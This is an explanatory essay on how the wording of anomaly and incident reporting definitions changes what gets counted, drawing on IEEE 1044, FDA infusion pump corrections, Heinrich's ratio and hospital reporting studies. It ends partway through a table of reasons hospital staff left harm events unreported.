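# How anomaly definitions shape what gets reported in safety-critical software

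## What anomaly, defect and incident mean, and the parts of a reporting definition

Organizations that build or run safety-critical software (software whose failure can injure people) keep records of what goes wrong with it, and the law requires many of them to send some of those records to a regulator. Both practices depend on a reporting definition, which is the full rule for deciding which events someone must report. The usual words in these rules are "anomaly", "defect", "malfunction" and "incident". Although people use these words almost interchangeably in conversation, the choice between them in a reporting system determines which events are recorded at all.

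An infusion pump is a bedside machine that delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. Suppose its software freezes during an infusion, a nurse restarts it, and the patient is unharmed. The freeze is an anomaly because the pump did not behave as expected. It may also be a malfunction, depending on what the manufacturer specified, since a pump may be designed to stop when it detects an internal error. It is not a harm event, because the patient was not hurt. The nurse would report the freeze if the hospital asks staff to report anything unusual, but not if it asks them to report only injuries. If the hospital asks for reports of malfunctions that could injure someone if they happened again, someone has to judge whether this one could.

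*Infusion Pump Software Correction*, a notice the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in February 2026, describes two flaws in Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump that the FDA and the company both call "anomalies". If a user typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and the rate exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library, pressing "Back" or "OK" triggered a fail-stop alarm and froze the screen. Staff might then have to reboot the pump, fetch another or let the fluid run in by gravity. After long use on battery power, the pump could also misjudge its remaining charge and shut down without the usual warnings. By 18 November 2025 the company had reported two serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA explains that the harm from an interruption depends on how long it lasts, how ill the patient is and which drug was running.

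### The vocabulary

The fullest attempt to distinguish these words for software is the *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies*, known as 1044, from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2010). The 1993 edition treated "anomaly" as a synonym for error, fault, failure, incident, glitch, defect and bug. In the 2010 edition, IEEE kept "anomaly" as the broad word for any irregularity or variance from expectations, but judged it too broad to be useful for precise communication, so it gave separate names to the things the word covers.

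Those names form a causal chain. An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result, as when a programmer of the pump's software overlooks leading zeros. The error leaves a defect in the product, a place where the product does not meet its requirements or specifications and needs repair or replacement. When the running software reaches the defect, a failure may follow, an event in which the system does not perform a required function within specified limits. The failure then causes a problem, IEEE's word for the difficulty a person has with a system in use. IEEE calls a defect a "fault" only if the software encounters it while running, so a defect that a reviewer finds and removes before then is never a fault.

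A defect is a condition and a failure is an event, so their counts can differ. In one of IEEE's worked examples, Sue cannot log in to a timesheet system because the password field is missing from the screen, and the next day Joe calls with the same complaint. That makes two failures and one defect. In another example, a reviewer notices that a requirements document gives amounts in thousands of dollars where it should give millions, which makes one defect and no failure. IEEE's treatment of the first example is inconsistent. The sample record marks Joe's failure as a "duplicate", which IEEE defines as another report of the same failure event, but the accompanying text presents Sue's and Joe's failures as distinct.

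Four more words matter for reporting, and IEEE 1044 defines none of them:

- A malfunction is a failure of a product to meet its specification or to perform as intended. The second half lets in products that match their specification and still do the wrong thing.
- An incident is an event that a given organization or law has decided to record or respond to, so its scope varies from rule to rule.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The frozen pump is one if the patient depended on the drug; with plain fluids running, it may have been only a nuisance.
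- A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and it exists before any event does. Software that freezes on 0010 is a hazard in every pump that runs it, including the pumps on which nobody has ever typed those digits.

A hazard can exist even when a device meets its specification. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a pump with its "Start Infusion" key next to its "Power" key, so a user may switch the pump off when trying to begin treatment, even though it may be working exactly as its designers specified.

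Working engineers do not use the words this consistently. In *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a 1999 text on software measurement hosted by Queen Mary University of London, "anomaly" usually means a deviation unlikely to cause a failure by itself, such as a badly chosen name in the code, which is milder than its meaning in IEEE 1044. "Defects" there normally covers both faults and failures, so the term does not distinguish the flaw from the event. In the newest standard in the area, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Incident management* (2026), a "problem" is the cause of one or more incidents, whereas in IEEE 1044 it is the trouble that a failure makes for a user. The 2026 standard also defines "incident" very broadly, to include any anomalous or unexpected event or condition at any point in a product's life, and notes that people also call incident reports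 anomaly reports, bug reports, defect reports, error reports and trouble reports.

IEEE 1044 no longer settles the matter either. IEEE moved it to inactive status in March 2020 through the administrative process for standards that have gone ten years without revision, and the working group is not developing a successor. The standard's distinctions are still the clearest available, which is a reason to use them as a base, but no company is obliged to follow them.

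Regulators seem fairly relaxed about terminology. *MedCon* (Craven, 2026), a report from a medical device conference, describes a talk in which the FDA's Tom Peter conceded "some ambiguity" between anomaly and defect. He said that every defect is an anomaly, but some anomalies turn out not to be defects. "We don't really care what you call it," Peter told the audience, so long as everyone in the organization understands the term in the same way. This is sensible advice within one company, but it doesn't help anyone compare two. In the 1999 text's example, a firm that measures faults per thousand lines of code may learn nothing from a competitor's figure if the competitor means something else by "fault".

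### Six parts of a reporting definition

Agreeing on the words would still leave most of the rule unwritten. IEEE does not decide which events an organization should count. It obliges the organization to name the reference standard that determines which behavior constitutes failure, to say who classifies each event and how to resolve disagreements, and to fix when in the product's life classification begins and ends. Rules with legal force usually need more than that, because they have to say how bad an event must be, how it must relate to the product, and when the duty to report begins. Put together, these requirements give six parts:

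1. The standard is what the event departs from, such as a written specification, the designer's intention or a user's expectation.
2. The harm threshold is the least severe consequence, actual or potential, that makes an event reportable.
3. The causal test is the link that must exist between the product and the event or its consequences.
4. Notice is the point at which an organization counts as knowing of the event, which starts the reporting clock.
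5. Scope is the set of products, places and phases of use that the rule covers.
6. The decider is the person or body that applies the rule to a particular event.

Whether an event counts as an anomaly or defect can depend on the standard used. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *anomaly* to include departures from specifications and user documents and also from "someone's perceptions or experiences", so the nurse's surprise is enough. IEEE's "defect" requires a departure from requirements or specifications. If nobody wrote down what the pump should do with leading zeros, a strict reader could say that it has no defect. The 1999 text avoids this result by comparing behavior with what the system was required to do, whatever the specification says, because requirements documents contain mistakes too. ISO/IEC/IEEE list "by design", which reflects the strict reading, among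 the common reasons for rejecting an incident report.

An aviation event can comply with separation rules and still differ from what an onlooker expects. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, a book chapter hosted by the University of Glasgow, opens with a member of the public who saw a small aircraft swerve to avoid another over Brisbane. Australian investigators reviewed the radar data and voice recordings and found no infringement of separation standards, since the controller had properly relied on one pilot to see and avoid the other aircraft. The investigators still published a report on the event.

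Harm thresholds differ most in whether potential harm counts. Version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix software fixed the two earlier anomalies but introduced a new one. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump could report a false battery-health value, typically 69 percent, and trigger an alarm that would shut it down within five minutes unless someone plugged it back in. (Fresenius Kabi had earlier told hospitals to replace both batteries at 70 percent or below.) By 30 April 2026 the company had reported no serious injuries or deaths, yet the FDA put this correction in its most serious category, along with the one that involved two injuries. A rule that counted only actual injuries would have classified the two corrections differently.

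Small differences in wording can change whether an event meets a threshold. On IEEE's sample scale, a failure is critical if it unavoidably disrupts essential operations "and/or" jeopardizes safety. For a critical defect, IEEE joins disruption, danger to safety and compromised security with "and". In one worked example, a security monitoring system ran out of battery because its designers had left out a low-power warning that the requirements called for. IEEE grades the failure as critical but the defect behind it as only major. The wording may explain the gap, but the gap may also be a slip, since IEEE defines a defect's severity as the highest failure impact that the defect could cause or did cause.

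Causal tests are hard to apply before anyone knows the cause, so the 1999 text recommends recording an "incident" first and calling it a failure only after someone has worked out how it relates to required behavior, because the trouble may lie in the hardware or with the operator. A finding of "operator error" can also be unreliable, since an incident that an investigator attributes to the user may come from a confusing design. In one of the FDA's pump examples, a patient returns from a walk and forgets to plug the pump in. The low-battery alarm sounds, but the speaker volume is too low for anyone to notice, and the pump stops. A manufacturer could plausibly leave this out if the test is whether the device caused the interruption. Leaving it out would be much harder to justify if the device need only have contributed. A causal test is also difficult to apply to another of the FDA's examples,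 in which a pump signals that it is inoperable but nobody can find anything wrong with it.

The date on which an organization has notice of an event can shift by months depending on how the definition treats notice. In IEEE's battery example, someone observes the failure on 4 February 2006, a colleague opens a report on 5 February, and the organization closes it on 9 June. A reporting clock could reasonably start on either of the first two dates, or whenever an engineer confirmed the cause in the following four months. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2024) sets an early date, treating an organization as aware when an employee has information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event.

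Outsiders most easily overlook a definition's scope, meaning when and under what conditions it applies. IEEE 1044 applies to any software in any phase of its life, so a freeze on the manufacturer's test bench should be recorded. A regulator's rule may apply only once the product is in use, or only under certain conditions of use. For example, a crash-reporting rule for automated cars can depend on whether the driving system was switched on.

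Usually several people decide in turn how to treat an event. The Glasgow chapter describes three judgments: the person who detects the event judges whether it merits a report, the person who receives the report judges whether to pass it on, and an investigator judges what to do about it. Only the last two judgments leave a record, because an event that the first person dismisses never enters the system. In one British intensive care unit, nurses submitted 621 reports over ten years and medical staff submitted 77, so the record mostly reflects nurses' judgment. The chapter cautions against reading this difference as under-reporting by doctors, because there were more nurses on each shift and they spent more time with patients.

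Later in the process, the organization that made the product tends to make the decision. IEEE specifies that severity be determined from the perspective of the organization responsible for the software engineering, which for the pump is the manufacturer, not the ward. ISO/IEC/IEEE's example process includes a "will not fix" outcome for incidents that are defects but that project management has chosen not to fix. In the same process, staff record the reason for each rejection so that the person who raised the incident can dispute it.

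### Internal and imposed definitions

A company writes its internal definition to find and fix flaws. It can make the definition wide, because an unnecessary entry wastes little more than some staff time, and it can change the wording whenever it likes. In the process Peter described at the conference, a device company records anomalies from every source, including testing, servicing and customer complaints, and then evaluates and investigates them. It puts anomalies that reveal no defect on a list of known anomalies, and it can leave fixes for lower-risk defects to a later release. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, also covers anomalies left in a release.

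A regulator writes its definition for a different purpose, to detect dangers across many companies that would not otherwise tell each other about them. Companies cannot adjust the wording and can be penalized for a missed report, while the regulator has to read the reports it receives. Both pressures favor a narrower rule with an explicit harm threshold, and they give companies a reason to care exactly where that threshold is set.

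Most organizations in a regulated field use several definitions at once because they answer to several audiences. According to the FDA, manufacturers, importers and hospitals each face separate mandatory requirements for infusion pump problems. The agency also advises hospitals to follow up their own occurrence reports and to look for patterns in "no problem found" messages. Wording also moves between regulators and hospitals. *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from the Texas university hospital UTMB, defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or perform as intended, and the US reporting rule, in the text that LegalFix reproduces, uses much the same words. The hospital's policy adds tests for when a malfunction is reportable, including whether the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is more than remote. A single regulator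 can also use two terms for nearly the same thing. The reporting rule uses "malfunction", while the federal rules on device surveillance, published in the eCFR, use "device failure" for a device that does not perform or function as intended.

One frozen pump could therefore produce a nurse's occurrence report, a repair ticket in the hospital's engineering department, a complaint file at the manufacturer, an entry in the manufacturer's software tracker and a report to the regulator. Each record has its own standard and threshold, and a different person or group decides whether to file it. If the pump works normally after the restart and the engineers find nothing wrong, the repair ticket may well be the last record made.

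## Theory: how a definition changes the count and what an organization learns

If a repair ticket is the last record of the frozen pump, the manufacturer's complaint count and the regulator's report count stay where they were, although the pump froze all the same. The number of reports that reaches any one reader is the product of four quantities:

R = N × d × c × f

R is the number of reports in a year, and N is the number of anomalies that occur. Someone notices a share d of those anomalies, the reporting definition covers a share c of the noticed ones, and people file reports on a share f of the covered ones. By definition, R = N × d × c × f, so R can change for four reasons. Only N depends on how the product behaves, and even N rises when a company sells more pumps.

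A definition sets c directly. If a regulator changes the harm threshold from "injured someone" to "could injure someone", many more events become reportable the next day, even though the pumps haven't changed.

The effects on d and f are less direct. People tend to stop looking for what does not count. Gray (2018), in *The Sociology of Near Misses*, describes how workers who live through the same close call many times come to regard it as a normal part of the job. Gray also warns researchers that asking people about near misses draws their attention to something they usually ignore, so the question can itself raise the number they notice. A hospital that wants near-miss reports is in effect always asking its staff that question. Equipment also affects d. 50SKYSHADES, reporting on a study of US airlines, mentions a month of surveillance data from four airports where no two aircraft collided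 on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Without the surveillance, d for those events might have been close to zero.

How often people file reports depends on how much trouble filing causes them. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, lists fear of punishment and lack of time among the reasons hospital staff under-report. A wider definition makes people spend more time on reports, and some of the additional reports will seem pointless to them, so f is likely to fall as c rises.

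### A worked example

Suppose a fleet of pumps produces 10,000 anomalies a year and staff notice half of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A harm-only rule requires staff to report events that injured a patient. These make up 0.2 percent of the anomalies staff notice, and because they are rare and serious, staff report 90 percent of them. A wider rule requires staff to report any event that could cause harm if it recurred. These events make up 5 percent of the anomalies staff notice, but because the wider rule takes more work and judgment to follow, staff report only 60 percent of them.

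| | Harm-only rule | "Could cause harm if it recurred" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered (c) | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Share filed (f) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reports a year | 9 | 150 |
| Expected wait for the first report of one particular defect | about 56 years | about 3 years |
| Chance of no report of that defect in five years | 91% | 22% |

The formula gives yearly totals of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 9 under the harm-only rule and 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 150 under the wider rule. The last two rows are for a single defect that causes 20 of the 10,000 anomalies. Under the harm-only rule, it produces 20 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.018 reports a year, so the expected wait for the first report is 1 ÷ 0.018, or about 56 years, and hospitals will have scrapped the pumps long before then. Under the wider rule, it produces 0.3 reports a year, so the expected wait is a little over three years.

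These waits assume that each of the 20 anomalies has the same chance as any other anomaly of ending in a report, and that their outcomes are independent. Real defects will often violate these assumptions. A defect that interrupts a heart drug is more likely than average to injure someone, so the harm-only report would come sooner. But a nurse who decides that a freeze is not worth reporting will probably decide the same way next time, which makes the expected wait longer under either rule.

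The wider rule may also reduce the reporting of injuries. If the lower filing rate applies to injuries as well as near misses, the regulator receives reports on only 6 of the 10 injuries that staff notice, compared with 9 under the harm-only rule. Since 20 injuries occur each year, the capture rate for injuries falls from 45 percent to 30 percent, even though the rate for all potentially harmful events rises from about 2 percent to 30 percent. People would probably still report injuries more readily than near misses, which would make the drop smaller, but nobody could tell from the total of 150 reports whether they had.

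The formula also shows how a false trend can arise. Suppose that under the wider rule N rises by 10 percent while c falls from 0.05 to 0.04. Since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, reports fall by 12 percent, from 150 to 132, even though the pumps misbehaved more often. New guidance could lower c without a formal amendment, and so could a new reviewer who reads "could cause harm" more strictly than the last one did. Anyone who knew both values of c could correct for the change, but finding them usually means applying the old and new rules to the same events for a while, and few organizations have a reason to do that unless they already suspect a problem.

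### The cost of a wide definition

This arithmetic is a reason to make every definition as wide as possible, but wider definitions also bring in more reports, and reading them costs money. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a companion to the Glasgow chapter on how incidents become reports, cites an estimate that the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots and others send voluntary confidential reports, spent about $3 million a year analyzing some 30,000 reports, or about $100 each. At that rate, reviewing the estimated 850,000 adverse events a year in Britain's National Health Service would cost around $85 million.

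These sums are small compared with the cost of an accident, but money isn't the only limit on review. Suppose a missed defect eventually does $10 million of damage. Reviewing a class of events at $100 each then pays for itself if one report in 100,000 leads to a defect of that kind that nobody would otherwise have found. Experienced reviewers are scarce, though, so an organization can't always buy more of their attention. A reviewer who has closed 200 trivial reports this month may well close the 201st the same way, even if it is serious.

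The National Academy of Engineering (2004), in *The Accident Precursors Project*, treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between two errors. If the threshold is too high, or the definition too precise, dangerous events go unreported, especially ones that nobody anticipated. If the threshold is too low, false alarms can overwhelm the reporting system, and people may conclude that the system has little value. To reduce both errors, an organization must learn more about which events are dangerous, and it learns this partly from reports.

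How much work a broad definition creates depends largely on what an organization must do with each report. The Academy says that the risk of overload is greatest where every report requires corrective action or substantial analysis. Some organizations therefore accept reports of minor departures and judge how serious each event was only when they screen the reports afterwards. Others restrict the term "precursor" to severe events, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. The first approach seems better suited to a young technology, where people don't yet know which minor events matter, but it only works if someone does the screening.

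More reports do not guarantee more learning. The ASRS definition was wide enough to capture the hazard of flying behind Boeing 757s, and Tamuz recounts that analysts noticed skilled pilots almost losing control in the planes' wake, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. But the finding did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and nobody took corrective action until wake turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

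### Learning from very few events

The case for collecting minor events starts with the fact that major ones are rare. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how organizations learn when they have very little experience to learn from. A company that has had one fatal accident can't estimate an accident rate from it, and may not be able to tell which of the conditions beforehand caused it.

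March and colleagues examine two strategies for learning from rare events. An organization can experience an event more richly by studying it in great detail and from several points of view, or it can simulate experience it has not had. Near misses help with simulation. The National Academy of Engineering borrows March and colleagues' phrase "small histories" for near misses, which are fragments of what an organization would go through in a real accident. If a definition counts only events that cause harm, the organization has only accidents to study, and a company that has not yet had an accident has no events of its own to learn from.

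March and colleagues also distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation of history and interpreting it correctly. An organization needs both, and a shared definition mainly helps with agreement. If everyone records a freeze that a restart fixes as a "nuisance alarm", the records will be consistent but may be wrong. Near misses are especially easy to misread. According to the airline study that 50SKYSHADES covered, people can take a near miss as proof that the system works or as evidence that it is vulnerable. The first reading can lead to what Georgetown University, writing about the same research, calls "normalization of deviance", in which a risky practice becomes commonplace because nothing bad has visibly followed. March and colleagues do not promise that either strategy leads to valid knowledge or better performance.

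### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

Collecting near misses helps prevent accidents only if the two share causes. The best-known claim that they do comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have drawn the ratio as a triangle or pyramid ever since, and many have concluded that cutting minor events will cut serious injuries in proportion.

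Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, argues that the ratio has no sound basis. Heinrich's original data are lost, and even the fifth edition's co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. The claim also changed without explanation. In the first edition all 330 accidents had the same cause, in the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. In the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, Heinrich attributed the ratio to a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that for the ratio to hold, over 4,500 of those cases would have had to be accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

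Heinrich's definitions are as much of a problem as the data. He defined a "major injury" as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, so an injury that needed anything beyond first aid could qualify. Manuele describes a safety director who believed that one death and 30 injuries with days off work had confirmed Heinrich's ratio, but under Heinrich's definition all 31 were major injuries and belonged in the top tier. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* makes a similar mistake by describing the middle tier as major injuries.

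Manuele also argues that serious injuries have not fallen in proportion to minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, US workers' compensation claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable incidents in the United States fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths reached an eight-year high of 5,190. This is good evidence against proportional reduction, though weaker than it looks. The second comparison is between a rate and a raw count, and the count grows with the workforce. Both comparisons also rely on reports. If workers became less willing to claim for small injuries, f would fall for those injuries and the gap would widen even if the workplaces had not changed.

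The same problem affects comparisons of injury-to-death ratios between groups of workers. According to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, US railroad employees on duty had 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries from 1997 to 2000, or one death for every 284 injuries. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or one death for every 47 injuries (the chapter prints 77). Contractors may do more dangerous work, or they may be more reluctant to report injuries.

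Larger studies have since given Heinrich's pyramid more support. Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, analyzed 28 months of data from more than 50,000 economic units in Chile. They rejected a constant ratio on statistical grounds but found the discrepancy so small that the pyramid holds for practical purposes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 establishments over 13 years. Establishments with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, and the association weakened as the incidents became milder. But whether the results formed a triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore divided incidents by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) used US mine safety data and found, with significant caveats, that lower-severity incidents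 can predict deaths in a later year.

Even if minor incidents predict serious ones, the two may not share a cause. A badly run mine could have many cut fingers and many roof falls for separate reasons. The evidence on causes is thinner than the evidence on prediction. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry that supports common causes, but also a study by Wright of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways that raises doubts. Technical faults made up 21 percent of the causal factors in Wright's near misses but only 1 percent in the unsafe acts, meaning actions by staff that undermined safety. Organizational and managerial factors made up 30 percent in the near misses and 54 percent in the unsafe acts. An analyst who looked at only one of these groups would misjudge the causes of the other. Accidents were reported to a different body,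 so Wright could compare only these two kinds of minor event and could not test directly whether either resembles an accident.

Some well-known accidents had clear forerunners. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that another US nuclear plant narrowly averted a similar accident two years before Three Mile Island, and that burst tires had punctured Concorde's fuel tanks on five flights before the crash in 2000. But writers pick such cases after the accident, when the relevant warning is easy to recognize, and they seldom count similar warnings that weren't followed by an accident.

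A reporting definition requires only that some harmless events have the same cause as harmful ones and that people can recognize enough of them, which is a weaker claim than Heinrich's ratio. Manuele accepts something close to this, allowing that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high energy source is present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contacts. The weaker claim is probably easier to defend for software than for minor injuries such as cut fingers, because the same code freezes a pump whether it is delivering saline or a heart drug. This does not mean that every anomaly deserves a report, since a misspelled label on a settings screen may be unable to cause an injury.

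### Incentives

People who know what a count is for will change how they count. *Sources of Failure*, from the same Glasgow series, observes that incident reports can be used to assess managers by whether incidents become fewer or less severe. A manager assessed this way can improve the figures by making the product safer, which lowers N, but it is usually quicker to decide that borderline events fall outside the definition or to let staff know that reports are unwelcome. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

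Counts can also rise when reporting protects the reporter. A pilot who reports to ASRS after an unintentional violation receives limited immunity from FAA sanctions. Tamuz found that some pilots send terse accounts that appear to serve only as protection, while others describe hazards in detail even when they have nothing to gain. She concludes that changes in the number of ASRS reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety.

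Legal exposure usually discourages reporting. A pilot who reports a near midair collision to the FAA's own reporting system may face enforcement action based on that report, while the same report to ASRS may bring immunity. Gray cites a study of North Sea oil workers in which contract and temporary staff limited their reporting to protect their jobs. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* quotes an FAA account that calls civil litigation "probably the most significant problem" for companies in sharing safety data. A record of a minor incident can also be evidence that an organization knew about it, and the chapter mentions the concern that courts may award punitive damages if the organization then failed to act on the causes.

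If writing "defect" in an email can trigger a reporting deadline or help a plaintiff, engineers have a reason to write "issue" instead. The official definition stays the same while c falls, and the records become harder to search because similar events now have different names. Similar events can also get different names when nobody is concealing anything. When two aircraft came too close, air traffic centers recorded either an "operational error" by the controller or a "pilot deviation", depending on whom they held accountable. Staff then analyzed and stored the two kinds of event in separate databases, which, Tamuz says, hindered the search for common causes.

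Protecting the reporter raises f, but usually means giving up some learning or accountability. ASRS removes the names of both pilots and airlines, so an airline cannot use the data to find problems specific to its own operations. American Airlines and the FAA tried a different approach. Pilots who report unintentional violations through the airline's program get an administrative reprimand instead of punishment, and the airline keeps the details. The FAA gives up some enforcement to learn about events it might otherwise never have heard of.

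### Bright lines and judgment

A bright-line trigger is a test that two people with the same facts should answer the same way, such as whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. A judgment-based trigger requires an opinion, such as whether the aircraft would probably have collided. US records of near midair collisions combine the two. The notes to *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC)* define an event as critical if chance, rather than the pilot's actions, prevented a collision, and they also count a separation under 100 feet as critical. The next category covers events that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, and their separation would "usually" have to be under 500 feet.

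Bright-line definitions keep c steady, which makes counts comparable from year to year, and a machine can often apply them. By 1986 the FAA had a computer system in air traffic control centers that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. Tamuz writes that counts from such systems tend to be more reliable than counts of voluntary reports, but the precise definitions mostly picked out conditions the FAA already knew about. ASRS, which invites people to report anything they consider significant, turned up causes nobody had thought to measure, including distraction from drinking coffee in the cockpit.

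A bright-line definition can also exclude dangerous events that narrowly fail to meet it. Air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it did not technically meet the definition of an operational error. Tamuz calls this "defining away" a danger. The controllers could leave the event unreported without lying or bending a rule, so an auditor checking compliance would have found nothing wrong.

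A judgment-based trigger could have caught the La Guardia event if the person applying it had been willing to report it. Such triggers are more exposed to the incentives above, because people can interpret "could cause harm" to suit themselves, and it is difficult to prove afterwards that they did so dishonestly. They are also hard on conscientious reporters, who have to guess how a regulator will judge the event once the outcome is known. Gray's question of how near an event must be to count as a near miss has no general answer, and two workers who see the same event may disagree in good faith about whether it counts.

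The National Academy of Engineering warns that it may be impossible to write a precise definition of reportable events for new or immature technologies. It also suggests that even a strict system with a high threshold may need a way for people to report new and unexpected events that they judge to be severe. An organization that accepts both kinds of report would do well to publish the count of events that meet the strict definition separately from the reports based on judgment. If it adds them together, a campaign that encourages staff to report more of their concerns will look like a decline in safety.

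## Comparison studies and experiments: the same events under different definitions

The worked example uses invented numbers because organizations rarely apply two definitions to the same events. Hospitals come closest to providing real numbers, because researchers can review patients' charts, decide for themselves what went wrong, and then check how many of those events a definition covers or a reporting system contains. Most harm in hospitals comes from drugs, procedures and infections, and nurses file most of the reports, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to software engineering teams. The reasons events are missed are more likely to apply, and some of them also appear in studies of spacecraft software.

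### One set of medication errors, counted twice

Published estimates of how often hospitals make medication errors range from 2 to 75 percent. Lisby, Nielsen and Brock (2010) reviewed this literature in *How are medication errors defined?* and found 26 different definitions among 203 studies that measured medication errors as their main outcome. Definitions may not explain the whole range, because hospitals differ in other ways too. In British studies that shared a definition, staff made errors in about 6 percent of non-intravenous doses and 35 percent of intravenous doses, although the second figure comes from only 154 opportunities for error. A hospital that gives more of its drugs intravenously could therefore have a higher error rate under any definition.

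In *How should medication errors be defined?*, Lisby, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) kept the data fixed and changed only the definition. A Danish panel of 12 physicians, seven pharmacists and six nurses agreed to count an error only if it was "causing harm or implying a risk of harming the patient", and settled on a list of 60 types of error. When the researchers applied the definition to data from an earlier hospital study, the error rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent.

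*Prioritising interventions against medication errors*, by Lisby, Larsen and colleagues, used data on 64 patients and 1,942 occasions on which an error could have happened. It reports 144 errors under the new definition. The earlier definition's rate of 34 percent would have given about 660, so the change removed almost four-fifths of the errors from the count, although the patients and charts were the same.

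The earlier study graded errors as potentially fatal, serious, significant or non-significant, and the new definition corresponded to the top two grades. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the harm threshold. In the reporting formula, only c changed, by a factor of between four and five. The researchers looked for errors themselves, by watching staff and reading charts, so the new definition could not affect how many errors people noticed or filed, though it could in a real reporting system.

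Lisby and colleagues also argue that the definition gives reproducible results across settings. It produced a rate of 8.0 percent in a psychiatric hospital and 7.3 percent in nursing homes, close to the 7.4 percent in the original data. This is fairly weak evidence, because a reliable definition should produce a higher rate in a setting where staff really do make more dangerous errors. For prescribing errors alone, the rates in four settings ranged from 3.7 to 11.4 percent. Having two teams grade the same charts separately would be a better test, since the definition depends on someone's opinion of what might have harmed a patient.

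### Harm that hospital reporting systems miss

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, compared what staff report with what a chart review finds. They looked for harm among 795 patients from three large US hospitals in October 2004, using each hospital's voluntary reporting system, a set of government indicators that detect harm automatically from the diagnosis codes on discharge records, and the Global Trigger Tool. With the Global Trigger Tool, nurses and pharmacists search patients' charts for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal lab result, and investigate whether each one points to an injury. A physician then signs off the findings.

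| Method | Harm events found | Share of harmed patients detected at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review with the trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Indicators based on discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 0% |

The last column, which is the more trustworthy one, comes from a separate check at one of the hospitals, where a local team reviewed every record it had on each patient in the study. The event counts add up to 393, the total for the study, so either no two methods found the same event or each event was counted under only one method. In the second case, staff at the other two hospitals may have reported more than four events. But at the hospital with the full review, staff reports identified none of the harmed patients.

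The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from the definition. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to, if it required extra monitoring, treatment or hospital time, or resulted in death. They counted these injuries whether or not they were preventable. A nurse who thinks the reporting system is for mistakes would leave out many of them, but nurses might also fail to notice injuries or have no time to write them up. The study measures the product of d, c and f and can't separate them.

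Classen and colleagues found harm in 33.2 percent of admissions, while older studies had found rates of 3.9 percent in New York and 2.7 percent in Utah and Colorado. They attribute some of the difference to their broader definition and some to hospital patients being sicker than they used to be. They also had an interest in a high count, because the institute that developed the trigger tool they used paid for part of the study and all of the researchers had ties to the institute. The three hospitals had unusually active safety programs, so the results may not be typical.

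Even this broad definition leaves out every near miss, and device failures account for only six of the 393 events.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, has better evidence on why staff leave events out. Physicians had reviewed the records of a national sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people, and identified 302 harm events. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event and, if not, why not. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14 percent. All 189 hospitals that answered had a system meant to capture every kind of patient harm.

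For another 25 percent of the events, administrators said that staff normally report events of that type but hadn't done so this time. The remaining 62 percent were events that, in the administrators' view, staff had not regarded as reportable. The reasons they gave correspond quite closely to the parts of a reporting definition:

| Why staff did not see the event as reportable | Share of all events | Part of the definition |
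|---|---|---|
| No perceptible error caused it | 12% | Causal test |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% | Standard |
| It did little harm, or staff relieved the harm | 11% | Harm threshold |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% | Scope |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% | Standard |
| Symptoms appeared only after discharge | 5% | None: staff could not see it |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% | Standard |
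| No reason given | 2% | Unknown |

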